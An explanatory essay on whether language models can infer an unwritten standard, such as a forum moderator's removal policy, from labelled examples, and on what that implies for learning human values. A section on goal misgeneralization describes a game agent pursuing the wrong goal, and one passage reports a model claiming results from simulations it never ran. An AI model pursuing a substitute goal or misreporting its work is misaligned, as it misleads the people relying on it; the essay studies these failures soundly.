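# Can language models infer an unwritten standard from examples, and what does this show about learning human values?

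## What it means to infer a standard that nobody wrote down

Inferring an unwritten standard means working out how people sorted a set of cases and applying the same standard to a new case. Children learn much of their vocabulary this way, and new employees learn much of their job. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can attempt it too when a user gives them a few sorted cases and a new one. Researchers study how well the models do this partly because it has everyday uses, such as filtering messages, and partly because people may have to convey their values to AI systems by judging cases.

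Suppose the moderator of an internet forum about bicycles has removed some posts and kept others over the years, but has never written a policy. She gives a language model twelve of these decisions, each a post labeled "removed" or "kept", and then a new post with no label. The five posts she removed all contain a link to a shop and all came from people with something to sell. None of the other seven has a link. In the new post, a longtime member answers a question about a worn part by linking to the shop that stocks it. The moderator would remove this post if she objects to links, but keep it if she objects to advertising. The model has to predict what she would do, but the twelve decisions fit both rules, as any short list of examples fits more than one rule.

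### What a model does with twelve decisions

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and outputs a probability for every fragment (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Software builds an answer one fragment at a time by picking a fragment, adding it to the text and running the function again. The probabilities depend on billions of numbers called weights, which developers set by training the model. During training, the model predicts the next fragment in enormous quantities of existing text, and a procedure adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. The text the user supplies is called the prompt. The moderator's prompt ends just after the new post, where a label belongs, and the twelve pairs before it make "removed" and "kept" the likely continuations. The model's prediction is whichever of the two has the higher probability.

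This use of examples is called in-context learning. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on OpenAI's model GPT-3, distinguishes prompts by the number of solved examples they contain: none ("zero-shot"), one ("one-shot"), or as many as fit, which at the time was typically 10 to 100 ("few-shot"). The moderator's twelve decisions make a few-shot prompt. The model's weights don't change while it processes them, so the decisions have no effect on how it responds to a new prompt that leaves them out.

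"Learning" may be too strong a word for some of what happens here. A model trained on internet text has seen a lot of forum moderation, and would guess that insults and spam get removed even if the moderator supplied no decisions. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) separated prior knowledge from what a model takes from the examples by reversing the labels in the prompt, so that, for instance, every favourable film review was labelled "negative". A model that follows the examples will reverse its answers, while one that relies on its existing associations will not. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 gave the true label 90.3% of the time when the prompt's labels were true and 22.5% of the time when all of them were reversed, so it was largely following the examples. Small models' answers hardly changed. All of these models are old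 now, but the ambiguity will remain, because a high score on the moderator's posts could come from her decisions or from general knowledge of what forums delete.

A model that already knows something about a community can partly predict what its moderators will remove. In *Decoding the Rule Book*, Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025) gave ChatGPT comments from 97 subreddits, Reddit's separately moderated forums, and asked which ones the moderators had removed. They showed it no past decisions. They scored it with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards a model both for finding the removed comments and for not flagging others. ChatGPT scored 0.56 when it did not know which subreddit a comment came from and 0.70 when it was given the subreddit's name. Adding the official rules helped on some subreddits, such as the fantasy football one, where the score rose from 0.32 to 0.48, but the overall score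 was no better, at 0.68. Kim and colleagues suggest that this is because most violations are of kinds that ChatGPT already treats as unacceptable, and because the stated rules often do not reveal the criteria that moderators actually apply.

Fine-tuning is the other main way to use past decisions. Developers continue training the model on labelled cases, which changes its weights. For each weight, the procedure uses the gradient to find whether a small increase or decrease would reduce the error on those cases, then adjusts the weight in that direction. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, distinguishes the two methods by whether the weights change. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an older and far smaller language model, separately for each community and reached 0.81. But their training sets had a median size of 17,928 comments, while ChatGPT had seen no decisions, so the gap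 doesn't show how well a model could do with twelve decisions.

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced a technique in which each example in the prompt contains intermediate reasoning steps as well as the answer, and the model writes its own steps for the new case. With eight such examples, Google's model PaLM 540B set a record on a collection of mathematical word problems. An instruction such as "Let's think step by step" can be enough on its own to make a model write out steps, according to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023). The steps can affect the answer because they become part of the text from which the model computes what comes next. For the bicycle forum, a model might write that sellers posted all five removed links, that this member is selling nothing, and that the post therefore stays. It might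 equally write that all five removed posts had links, that this one has a link too, and that it should therefore be removed. These steps can't be checked the way arithmetic can, because they concern a stranger's taste in forum posts.

### Four things the phrase can mean

Suppose the model answers "kept" and the moderator agrees. People who say the model has inferred her standard could mean at least four different things, and evidence for one can be poor evidence for the others.

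In the least demanding sense, a model has inferred a forum moderator's standard if it can predict her decisions on new posts of the usual kind. To test this, researchers keep some of her past decisions, called held-out cases, out of the prompt and count how many the model predicts correctly. If nearly every shop link on the forum comes from a seller, a model that relies only on links will do very well, and a moderator who only wants help with the daily queue may have no reason to mind.

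The difference between links and selling will matter to her when the posts change. A forum essay on concepts, *What is a definition, how can it be extrapolated?*, describes someone who grew up among small black dogs and never saw another black object of that size. "Small and black" fits every dog this person has met, but elsewhere it also fits small black rocks and excludes white poodles. Links and selling are similarly confounded on the bicycle forum. They always occur together in the examples, so the labels cannot show which of them matters. Predicting correctly after superficial cues change is therefore a separate achievement, and held-out cases from the same queue do not test it. Testing it requires cases where one feature appears without the other.

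*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses a test built on this principle. The prompt shows 5, 20 or 40 choices by one user, who always prefers, for example, a formally worded option that avoids harm to an informally worded one that favors justice. The test question then swaps the styles, so that the user's apparent value points to one option and their apparent taste in language to the other. In the moderator's case, the helpful member's link separates the two possible explanations in the same way, as would an advertisement with no link.

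A third achievement is articulation, or putting the inferred rule into words. The moderator might ask for this because she would like to have a written policy. Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *HERO'S JOURNEY*, measured articulation and performance separately in a text game where the weapon that defeats a guardian depends on the guardian's class and role. The player sees accounts of earlier quests and must work out the connection. The performance score combines how often the model wins with how few attempts it needs. The articulation score, from 0 to 2, rates the model's description of the rule against the true one. Across 48 pairings of a model with a task, the two scores tended to rise together (a rank correlation of 0.54, where 1 would be perfect agreement), but in a cluster of pairings the descriptions scored near zero while success varied widely. Zheng and colleagues attribute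 part of that success to copying, because when there are few weapons to choose from, a model can often be right by picking one that appeared in the accounts. A model that performs well but describes the rule poorly may therefore have inferred a rule that it fails to put into words, or it may not have inferred one.

The remaining achievement is to act on the standard as a goal. Suppose the moderator goes on holiday and gives the model her account, with the power to delete posts and warn members. Even if the model labelled every test post correctly and wrote an excellent policy against advertising, it could still spend the fortnight deleting whatever draws complaints. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) uses the term in its title for failures in which a system keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues an undesired goal. The best-known case comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement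 Learning* (2021), where a program learned to play a video game by trial and error. As *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) recounts, the program received a reward if and only if it collected a coin, which was normally at the end of the level. When the experimenters moved the coin, the program ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

That program acquired its goal through training that changed its weights, whereas a model given twelve examples in its prompt learns from them without any change to its weights. But the definition in *Goal Misgeneralization* applies to any method of learning, and the test has the same form in both cases. Researchers put the system in a situation where the intended standard and a rival aim call for different actions, and watch what it does. Incompetence can look like a wrong goal in such a test. In the game of Zheng and colleagues,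 GPT-5.4-mini was markedly better at naming the right procedure in a single answer than at carrying it out over many moves, but this is not evidence that its goal was for the guardian to win.

### Hidden rules and standards that their holders cannot state

The experimenters wrote the rule in the game. The same is true of a puzzle that *Failing to Falsify* (2026) gives language models. The model is told that the numbers 12, −36, −36 follow a secret rule, then proposes its own triples and gets a "yes" or "no" for each. In a worked example, the rule is that all three numbers are even. A first guess, that the second and third numbers are equal, fails when 2, 4, 6 also gets a "yes". Anyone who knows the rule can judge any possible triple and check the model's final answer against the rule. The model can be scored exactly because the right answer does not depend on how anyone reacts to a triple.

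The moderator may have a rule that she has never written down. If so, she could write it out in an hour, and the model's statement of her policy could be checked against it, as in the puzzle. But she may instead decide post by post and be unable to give a rule that matches her own record. Then we can only check whether the model's statement predicts what she does. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) encountered both situations in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, when they trained programs on people's choices between pairs of short video clips. They could measure a program's performance directly when a known formula defined good behaviour. For behaviour with no such formula, such as a simulated robot's backflip, they had to publish the videos and ask a person to judge the result.

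Asking the person has its own difficulty, because judging cases can change their standard. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine software practitioners grade the output of a language model that extracted names from tweets. Two of them at first failed any output that contained something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. Some participants went back and changed earlier grades, and one twice gave a bad grade only to stay consistent with previous ones. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift, and they question whether a "ground truth" set of labels exists. The sample is small, but *iRULER* (2026) reports a similar finding. People who wrote their own marking schemes for prose found flaws in their criteria and sharpened them while applying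 them to texts.

A standard is harder to infer when several moderators apply it. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) examined 4.3 million moderation actions from 24 subreddits, most of them political or controversial, and found that 13.5% belonged to cases in which moderators had contradicted one another. Some of these disputes are trivial. Bots took part in nearly half of the disputed actions, and one bot had removed a comment because the word "entrenched" contains the banned string "tren". In the rest, humans overruled other humans. To score models, the paper counted the last action in each case as correct, which is sensible but means that accuracy measures agreement with whoever acted last. The best of the six models had an F1 score, averaged over both labels, of 0.61 on undisputed human decisions and about 0.51 on disputes between humans, which is not far from guessing.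 We can't tell from the lower score alone how often the model missed a community's standard and how often the community had not settled on one.

### Why value learning meets the same difficulty

Value learning is the project of getting an AI system to acquire human values from evidence about people, without a written specification of those values. It faces the moderator's problem on a larger scale. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), an essay calling for experiments on how people answer questions about their values, starts from the premise that human values are too complex for simple rules, and that people with correct intuitions may be unable to specify the rules behind them. They may still be able to say whether a particular action or outcome is better or worse. The essay therefore proposes asking people many such questions and training a model on the answers, in the hope that it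 will reproduce their judgement in new situations. The backflip is a small example of this approach. Christiano and colleagues had no obvious formula for a good backflip, but they could train one with about an hour of people's comparisons. The extent to which learning values resembles sorting posts is disputed, and the essay itself warns that quick answers contain biases, so a model could predict them perfectly and still miss what people would endorse on reflection.

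Psychology gives some support to the premise that judging is easier than explaining, though the evidence is weaker than its fame suggests. In *Just wrong?*, McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) study moral dumbfounding, in which people hold on to a moral judgement they can give no reason for. In one of their scenarios, a research assistant takes home and eats meat from a body that a laboratory was about to discard. Participants count as dumbfounded if they still call this wrong after hearing the usual objections answered, and admit they have no reason. For almost two decades, the evidence consisted of one unpublished study of 30 people. Critics then found that participants readily endorse reasons when someone offers them, and that the effect almost disappears once those participants are excluded. McHugh and colleagues reply that about half of these exclusions were mistaken.

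Value learning requires only that people be better at judging cases than at writing rules, and whether they are varies with the task. In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024) had 37 people without programming experience build personal filters for YouTube comments by labelling examples, writing keyword rules and describing in plain language what they wanted removed. Participants found labelling easiest when their preferences were "ill-defined but intuitive", but the plain-language descriptions generally produced better filters, and did so faster.

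## What a set of examples can and cannot settle

Any set of labeled cases fits more than one rule, even when people find the cases easy to label. Philosophers worked on this problem long before language models existed, and in their versions adding more examples does not solve it.

### Grue and quus

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman posed the problem with an invented colour word, "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before some chosen future date, or if it is blue and no one examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and so also grue. The evidence therefore fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the second implies that any emerald first examined after the date will be blue. Nobody expects blue emeralds, and Goodman asked what justifies ruling them out.

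Whether a word's definition has to mention a date depends on which words we start with, so the date in the definition of "grue" does not rule it out. A second word, "bleen", applies to things that people examine before the date and find blue, and to all other things that are green. Someone who had grown up using "grue" and "bleen" would need to mention the date to define "green". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014), the paradox shows that learning by induction requires a distinction between projectible predicates, which we may carry over from examined cases to new ones, and non-projectible ones. Goodman drew this distinction by looking at how people had used predicates in the past. They have used "green" in a great many predictions and "grue" in none, so he called "green" entrenched. Entrenchment is a fact about speakers and their habits, so we cannot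 discover it by examining emeralds.

Saul Kripke found a related puzzle in Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on following a rule. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality*, a person has never dealt with numbers larger than 57. Everyone has some such limit, since a person can deal with only finitely many numbers. The person is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "+" the person has always meant "quus", a function that gives the ordinary sum for numbers up to the limit and 5 for anything beyond it. Every sum the person has done fits both functions, so the sceptic asks why the right answer isn't 5.

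Goodman's puzzle is about what the evidence supports. Kripke's sceptic goes further and asks what fact about a person, including anything in their own mind, made "+" mean addition. On the bicycle forum, the sceptic would ask whether the moderator was following one rule or the other before the longtime member's link arrived. Kripke set out the argument without endorsing it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* point out. Someone testing a language model can usually ignore the sceptic's question, because the moderator will give a verdict on the post either way. The question is harder to ignore when people change their criteria as they grade, because they could be either discovering their standard or making it up.

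### Counting the rules that remain

Suppose that only four yes/no features of a post could matter to the moderator: whether it links to a shop, whether its author is selling something, whether it answers a question and whether its author is new. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible kinds of post. A policy assigns "removed" or "kept" to each kind, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible policies. Her first decision about each kind rules out half of the remaining policies. After she has judged ten kinds, six remain unjudged, and 2⁶ = 64 policies fit all her decisions.

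For each of the six remaining posts, 32 of the 64 surviving policies remove it and 32 keep it. A learner that began by treating all 65,536 policies as equally plausible therefore still gives each of these posts a 50% chance of removal, as it did before seeing the ten decisions.

Confounded features make the standard harder to infer. If every shop link comes from a seller and every seller posts a link, only eight of the 16 kinds reach the moderator. Even if she judged all eight many times, 256 policies would still fit her record.

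A learner can do better only by favouring some policies in advance. A learner that assumes a single feature decides everything has eight rules to consider, because there are four features and the moderator might remove posts when the feature is present or when it is absent. Three well-chosen decisions will then identify the right one. But this learner can never discover that the moderator removes links from sellers and leaves other links alone, since that rule uses two features.

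Giving every possibility the same weight does not avoid favouritism either, because the result depends on what counts as a possibility. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (Wu, 2026) discusses David Hume's example of a die with one mark on four faces and another mark on the other two. If every face is equally likely, the first mark is twice as likely as the second. Similarly, a learner that gives equal weight to every policy can learn nothing about unjudged posts from the judged ones. If it instead gave equal weight to every short English description of a policy, it would favour policies that English can express briefly.

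### The Bayesian account

Bayes' rule describes how a learner should combine what it assumed beforehand with what the examples show:

P(rule | examples) ∝ P(rule) × P(examples | rule)

The first term on the right, the prior, is how plausible the rule was before the examples. The second, the likelihood, is how probable these examples would be if the rule were true. The term on the left, the posterior, is how plausible the rule is after the examples. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Multiplying each rule's prior by its likelihood, then scaling the results so that they add up to 1, gives the posteriors.

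Language models contain no line of code that does this. But Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, argued that training to predict text can produce much the same behaviour. Their illustration is a prompt stating that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, and ending with "Marie Curie was", which GPT-3 completes with "Polish". In training, a model meets many short biographies that go from name to nationality to occupation. To predict the next word in one of them, it helps to work out what sort of document this is. Xie and colleagues call the hidden property a concept, and suggest that a model facing a list of examples likewise infers the concept they share. Its prediction is then an average over concepts, each weighted by its posterior:

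p(label | prompt) = Σ p(label | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

Xie and colleagues proved a version of this for artificial text whose statistics they controlled, assuming that the model reproduces those statistics perfectly. The proof tracks the ratio of the probability of the examples under a wrong concept to their probability under the right one. If each example is half as probable under the wrong concept as under the right one, the wrong concept's relative weight falls by a factor of about a thousand after ten examples. As the number of examples grows without limit, the model's predictions become as good as possible. This requires the right concept to differ from every rival by more than the noise introduced by the prompt's format, which is unusual for a document, a condition they call distinguishability.

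The examples can't distinguish the rule about links from the rule about selling, because both give the same verdict on every post in the queue. Xie and colleagues also prove that the error stays small in such cases, since concepts that the examples can't distinguish produce similar outputs. But this guarantee covers only new cases that come from the same source as the examples, and the longtime member's link is unlike anything in the queue.

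The prior also limits what examples can teach. Xie and colleagues trained small models on text generated from five concepts. The models learned from prompts whose examples used one of the five, but failed when the examples used other concepts, no matter how many examples the prompt contained. A large model's training text covers far more concepts, and nobody has a list of them, so it is hard to say when a forum's house rules would fall outside those concepts.

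### A worked example

The user from the *Deep Value Benchmark* may care about avoiding harm or may just like formal prose, and every choice so far fits both hypotheses. We assume a prior of 30% for avoiding harm and 70% for formal prose, which leans towards style as models did on that benchmark. We also assume that people mistakenly choose against their own standard 10% of the time.

Each of the user's choices then has a likelihood of 0.9 under both the value hypothesis and the style hypothesis. Because each choice multiplies both products by 0.9, their ratio stays at 3 to 7 no matter how many choices the user makes.

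| Choices seen | Value: prior × likelihood | Style: prior × likelihood | Posterior for value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.70 | 30% |
| 1 confounded | 0.27 | 0.63 | 30% |
| 40 confounded | 0.0044 | 0.0103 | 30% |
| 40 confounded, 1 separating | 0.0040 | 0.0010 | 79% |
| 40 confounded, 2 separating | 0.0036 | 0.0001 | 97% |

In the fourth row, the user picks an informally worded option that avoids harm over a formal one that favours justice. This choice has a probability of 0.9 if the user cares about harm and 0.1 if the user cares about style, so it multiplies the odds that the user cares about harm rather than style by nine, with or without the forty earlier choices.

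The effect of one such choice on the posterior depends on the prior and on how often people slip. If the prior on the value were 5%, the choice would raise it only to 32%. If people slipped 30% of the time, a 30% prior would rise to 50%.

The flat rows also depend on the assumption that people are equally careful about values and style. If people instead go against their values 5% of the time and against their taste in prose 15% of the time, twenty choices without a lapse are about nine times as likely when the user is following a value as when they are following a taste. The posterior for the value rises to 80%, even though the user has never had to choose between the two. So confounded examples can teach a learner something, but only if it has a belief about how people make mistakes, which has to come from somewhere other than the labels.

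### Whether models update this way

The calculation describes what an ideal learner would do with those priors, but researchers disagree about whether language models behave like one. One test is to show a model the results of, say, fifty patients and have it predict the next result, either immediately or after generating results for more patients and adding them to the prompt. If the model follows Bayes' rule, its average prediction over many repetitions should be the same either way, because the generated results add no information. Statisticians call this the martingale property.

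Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested whether models from GPT-3 to GPT-4 learn from examples in a Bayesian way. The simplest data were fifty flips of a biased coin. When the models generated 25 more flips, most passed the test, with GPT-4 the main exception. When they generated a hundred, violations became more frequent. All but one model failed when the data were numbers from a bell curve. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. They give short runs the most weight because they accept that any approximation will drift over a long enough run. However, the models did best on short runs of coin flips.

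Newer models can do better by reasoning at length before they answer. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) invented families of proteins and had models work out from experimental results which of eight proteins they were dealing with. Models that answered immediately did poorly, and even the better ones, which often named the most likely protein, gave it far too much or too little probability. With reasoning switched on, the same models came close to the exact answer. In a harder version with no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro at first reported the output of simulations it had never run, but it matched the ideal learner once the researchers let it run code.

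Filbry and colleagues put the eight hypotheses, the prior and the likelihoods in the prompt, so this is good evidence that a current model can apply Bayes' rule when it is given all three. But the moderator supplies only posts and labels, and the model has to work out the rest itself.

Others continue to defend the Bayesian account as a description. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends it from toy problems to large models in practical use. *Position* (2026), a position paper on AI agents, interprets the conflicting results as showing that models can be roughly Bayesian in some conditions and not in others, depending on their training data and the prompt's design. That seems the most reasonable reading for now. For someone writing a prompt, it may matter more that training fixes the balance between prior and evidence. According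 to *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026), users have no direct way to adjust that balance. The moderator can only ask a model in words to give more weight to her twelve decisions and less to its general knowledge of forums, and it may not do so.

The labels underdetermine the standard however this dispute is resolved. A model that departs from Bayes' rule still has to choose between links and selling, and the labels don't determine which is right. Bayes' rule only makes it easy to see where the choice comes from.

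### How the examples were chosen

Two rules that fit every example can still have different likelihoods if the learner knows how the examples were chosen. Psychologists study this with the number game, in which people see a few numbers from 1 to 100 and judge which others belong to the same concept. Suppose the numbers are 2 and 8, which fit both "even numbers" and "powers of two". If someone drew them at random from the concept, each had a 1 in 50 chance under the first rule, because the range has fifty even numbers, and a 1 in 6 chance under the second, counting the powers of two from 2 to 64. The pair is therefore (50/6)², or about 69, times as likely under "powers of two". With four such numbers, the factor would be nearly 5,000.

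According to the size principle, examples drawn from within a category favour the rule that covers the fewest cases among the rules that fit. This inference is only as reliable as the assumption that the examples were drawn from within the category. *A Bird's-Eye View of Naming Game Dynamics* (2020) calls that assumption strong sampling, and applies it to a child who learns the word "cat" from adults pointing at cats. Adults rarely point out things that are not cats, and the child doesn't seem to need such counterexamples.

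How strongly the examples favor one rule over another depends on how the moderator chose them. Suppose that half of all shop links on bicycle forums come from ordinary members. If she picks five posts at random from everything she has ever removed, and all five are sellers' links, that is strong evidence against a rule that removes every shop link. Under that rule, the chance of drawing five sellers' links would be 1 in 32. Under the narrow rule, "remove shop links posted by sellers", it would be certain, and the longtime member's post should stay. But if the twelve posts are simply the last twelve that arrived, the absence of members' links shows only that no member happened to post one that week. Both rules would have given those posts the same labels, so the examples would no longer favor the narrow rule by a factor of 32.

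Prompts seldom include an explanation of how the examples were chosen. If an experimenter deliberately leaves out the cases that would distinguish two possible standards, a model that treats the examples as random draws will mistake the omission for evidence about which standard applies.

People seem to follow the size principle at least some of the time. *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains* (Peterson and Griffiths, 2017) found support for it in a varied collection of datasets. Results from the number game itself are less clear. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bazigaran and Sohn, 2025) compared human answers on 255 sets of numbers with those of OpenAI's o1-mini, and fitted Bayesian models to both. A version without the size principle fitted the human answers slightly better than the standard one (a mismatch of 0.33 against 0.36,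 where 0 is perfect).

For o1-mini, the best fit came from a version with no prior, which picks whichever rule makes the examples most probable. This explains why the model, when shown a single number such as 15, mostly accepted 15 and nothing else, whereas people guess that nearby numbers or other multiples of five belong too. Without a prior, the size principle favours the narrowest rule that fits the examples, which is the set of examples itself. o1-mini is an old model, and the other models in the comparison showed even less structure, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. It does show why a learner needs a prior, since one that relies on likelihood alone never generalises.

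### Carrying a category into new surroundings

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, describes the same gap in terms of definitions in *What is a definition, how can it be extrapolated?* An ostensive definition consists of pointing at examples and leaving the audience to extend them in a natural way. Armstrong uses "distinction" for any test that sorts members from non-members among the things one expects to encounter. For someone who had grown up among small black dogs, "small and black" was a good distinction for identifying dogs until they came across black rocks.

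Armstrong's best illustration is the old story in which Plato defined humans as featherless bipeds. Diogenes plucked a chicken and announced that it was Plato's man, so Plato added "with broad flat nails" to the definition. Armstrong is interested in the fact that Plato knew at once that the chicken wasn't human and changed the definition to exclude it. The definition had been good enough to pick out humans in Athens, but Plato's understanding of the category didn't depend on it.

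A distinction becomes even less reliable when someone tries to exploit it. The weight of a factory's nails is a fair guide to its productivity until the managers learn that they are judged by weight and start making heavier nails. Similarly, if a model had inferred a rule against links, advertisers could get around it by leaving the link out.

Armstrong suggests that neural networks typically learn distinctions when we want them to extend the examples naturally. The contrast is useful, but it depends on what makes one extension more natural than another, which was Goodman's question. Armstrong grants that there could be many candidates for the natural extension. Part of his answer is that nobody learns a category from the examples alone. People who meet their first dog already know that animals persist through time and look different from behind, and they apply this to the dog. In Bayesian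 terms, this knowledge is a prior learned from other categories.

He also claims that the result of repeatedly extending a category can depend on the order of the steps. Someone who has seen only small black dogs and then meets wolves and Saint Bernards could reasonably stretch "dog" to include both. If they settle into that usage before meeting the whole animal kingdom, they end up with a category of dogs and wolves together. Someone who goes straight from small black dogs to the whole animal kingdom might end up with just the dogs. One commenter on the essay found the general claim plausible but not this example, and could not think of a better one.

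Bayes' rule alone doesn't make the order of examples matter, because multiplying likelihoods in a different order gives the same product. Order matters when a learner treats its own earlier guesses as data. Falck and colleagues found models doing something close to this with invented coin flips. It could easily happen on the forum too. If the moderator's software adds each of the model's decisions to the prompt as another example, the first borderline post the model sees may shift its verdicts on all the later ones.

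### Behaviour, preferences and mistakes

So far, the moderator's decisions have counted as good evidence of her standard, apart from occasional slips. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what happens without that assumption. They model a person as a reward function, which specifies how much the person wants each outcome, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's good sense, biases and blunders. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both the reward function and the planner from it.

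Even if an observer could predict what a person will do in every situation, that behaviour would be compatible with any reward function, because the planner (the rule that turns a reward function into behaviour) could ignore the reward function and produce the same behaviour.

Preferring simple explanations does not get around this result, though most people would like to dispose of grue that way. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the explanation, and find that several absurd explanations of the moderator's behaviour are about as simple as any explanation could be. She might want nothing at all and merely behave as she does. She might be perfectly rational and want, in each situation, only to do exactly what she then does. Or she might want the reverse and be perfectly irrational, so that she always acts against her own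 desires. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce her behaviour, and these three contain hardly anything else.

A reversed version of the sensible explanation also fits the moderator's behaviour. It reverses both everything she wants and the way her planner responds to wants, so the two reversals cancel, and the program is barely longer. The worked example has the same flaw. A user who cares about avoiding harm and slips 10% of the time makes the same choices as one who wants to cause harm and slips 90% of the time, so no further choices could distinguish them. The calculation excluded the second user only because it assumed that people mostly do what they want.

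Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion that a preference for simplicity would lead an observer astray rests partly on a conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the absurd ones. Their reasons are plausible. A full account of someone's irrationality would have to state, for example, how much an irrelevant number changes what that person will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect for wine. People also disagree about which choices are mistakes, and change their minds when the question is worded differently. But the measure of simplicity also depends on the programming language, and one could rig a language to make the sensible explanation short.

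A model can still predict the moderator's decisions, because all of the explanations predict the same ones. Which explanation is correct matters if she wants help with what she was trying to do. Suppose she once removed a harmless post at two in the morning because its author had annoyed her that day. A model that predicts her well will remove similar posts at that hour. To identify the removal as a mistake, the model would need information about what she cares about from a source other than the record of her decisions.

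Armstrong and Mindermann call such views normative assumptions and point out that people must have them. We judge what others want and when they are acting against their own interests, and we often agree. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, we must be relying on shared assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that we did not get from observation. Some researchers have proposed that language models could supply these assumptions because they have absorbed so much human writing. The theorem can't settle whether they do, because it applies to every possible learner. It shows that a learner needs a prior as well as observations, but not how closely any particular model's prior resembles ours. Finding that out takes experiments, and the simplest use rules that the experimenter made up.

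## Experiments with invented rules

As in the number puzzle, an experimenter who makes up the rule can score a model's answers exactly. She can also pick a rule that could not have appeared in the model's training data. An early dispute over whether models use the labels in a prompt at all showed why this matters.

### Whether models use the labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) compared three kinds of prompt on 26 existing datasets, covering tasks such as spotting hate speech and deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. The prompts contained no examples, sixteen correctly labelled examples, or sixteen examples with randomly chosen labels. Correctly labelled examples improved scores considerably, but randomly labelled ones were nearly as good, scoring 0 to 5 percentage points lower across six models up to the size of GPT-3, each used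 in two ways.

Other changes to the prompt lowered scores more. Replacing the example texts with random sentences from an unrelated source mostly reduced scores by 3 to 16 points. Min and colleagues concluded that examples mainly show a model what kind of text to expect, which labels are available and how to format an answer. If so, the bicycle moderator could shuffle her labels among the twelve posts and get much the same predictions.

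Models can't do well with random labels on every rule. A model trained on the internet can already recognise hate speech, so it can still do so when the examples are labelled at random. With only two labels, about half of the random ones are also correct by chance. But if a moderator had a standard that nobody could guess, random labels would give the model no way to learn it.

Jerry Wei and colleagues used two designs to test whether a model learns from the examples or relies on prior knowledge. The first, described earlier, flips the labels so that they contradict what the model already knows. The second uses meaningless labels, such as "foo" for an unfavourable review and "bar" for a favourable one. Prior knowledge can't help the model choose between these labels, because nothing in the training text connects praise with "bar".

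| Labels in the prompt | Label on a favourable review | Answer from prior knowledge alone | Answer from the examples alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | "positive" | "positive" | "positive" |
| Random | either, by chance | "positive" | a guess |
| Flipped | "negative" | "positive" | "negative" |
| Meaningless | "bar" | a guess | "bar" |

Jerry Wei and colleagues found that meaningless labels reduced accuracy only a little in large models but a lot in small ones. On one task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, Google's PaLM was near chance with 8 billion weights and with 62 billion, but well above it with 540 billion. The researchers also tested models on an invented rule, which labeled lists of sixteen whole numbers by whether a hidden formula put them above or below a threshold. The largest model in OpenAI's Codex family beat guessing by 19%, and the smaller ones by no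 more than 9%. General knowledge doesn't help with a newly invented formula, so the largest model must have learned something from the labels.

The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. GPT-3 was the largest model that Min and colleagues had tried, and every version of it behaved like a small model in the flipped-label test. The large models also didn't follow the examples completely. Text-davinci-002's accuracy fell to 22.5%, but it would have fallen to 9.7% if the model had reversed every answer.

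Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, tested random labels again. For every number of examples that would fit in the prompt, they recorded the probability a model gave to the correct label, as well as whether its first choice was right. Random labels almost always made these probabilities worse if the model had been better than guessing to begin with. For the largest model, LLaMa-2-70B, this happened on all nine tasks. Kossen and colleagues suggest that Min and colleagues missed the effect because they used accuracy, a coarse measure, with only sixteen examples and mostly small models.

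They also gave the models a task that no training text could contain, which was to tell which of two of the paper's authors had written each message in their private correspondence. Nearly all the models did better than chance. This task resembles the moderator's case more closely than a hidden formula does. The two authors would have struggled to write down what distinguishes their styles, yet every message has a correct label.

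With flipped labels, the models' accuracy rose well above chance, but their predictions remained less certain than with ordinary labels, and adding examples eventually stopped narrowing the gap. Telling the models about the flip helped at first and then made no difference. Kossen and colleagues conclude that examples cannot fully overcome what a model learned in training, and say this contradicts Jerry Wei and colleagues. But a model can reverse most of its answers while still giving the old ones too much probability, so both sets of measurements could be right.

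The order of the examples mattered too. Kossen and colleagues gave models equal numbers of ordinary and flipped examples, with the ordinary ones first, the flipped ones first, or the two alternating. The models' answers tended to match whichever kind came last. This might help a moderator whose standard has drifted, but if her standard is stable, it gives her latest few decisions too much influence.

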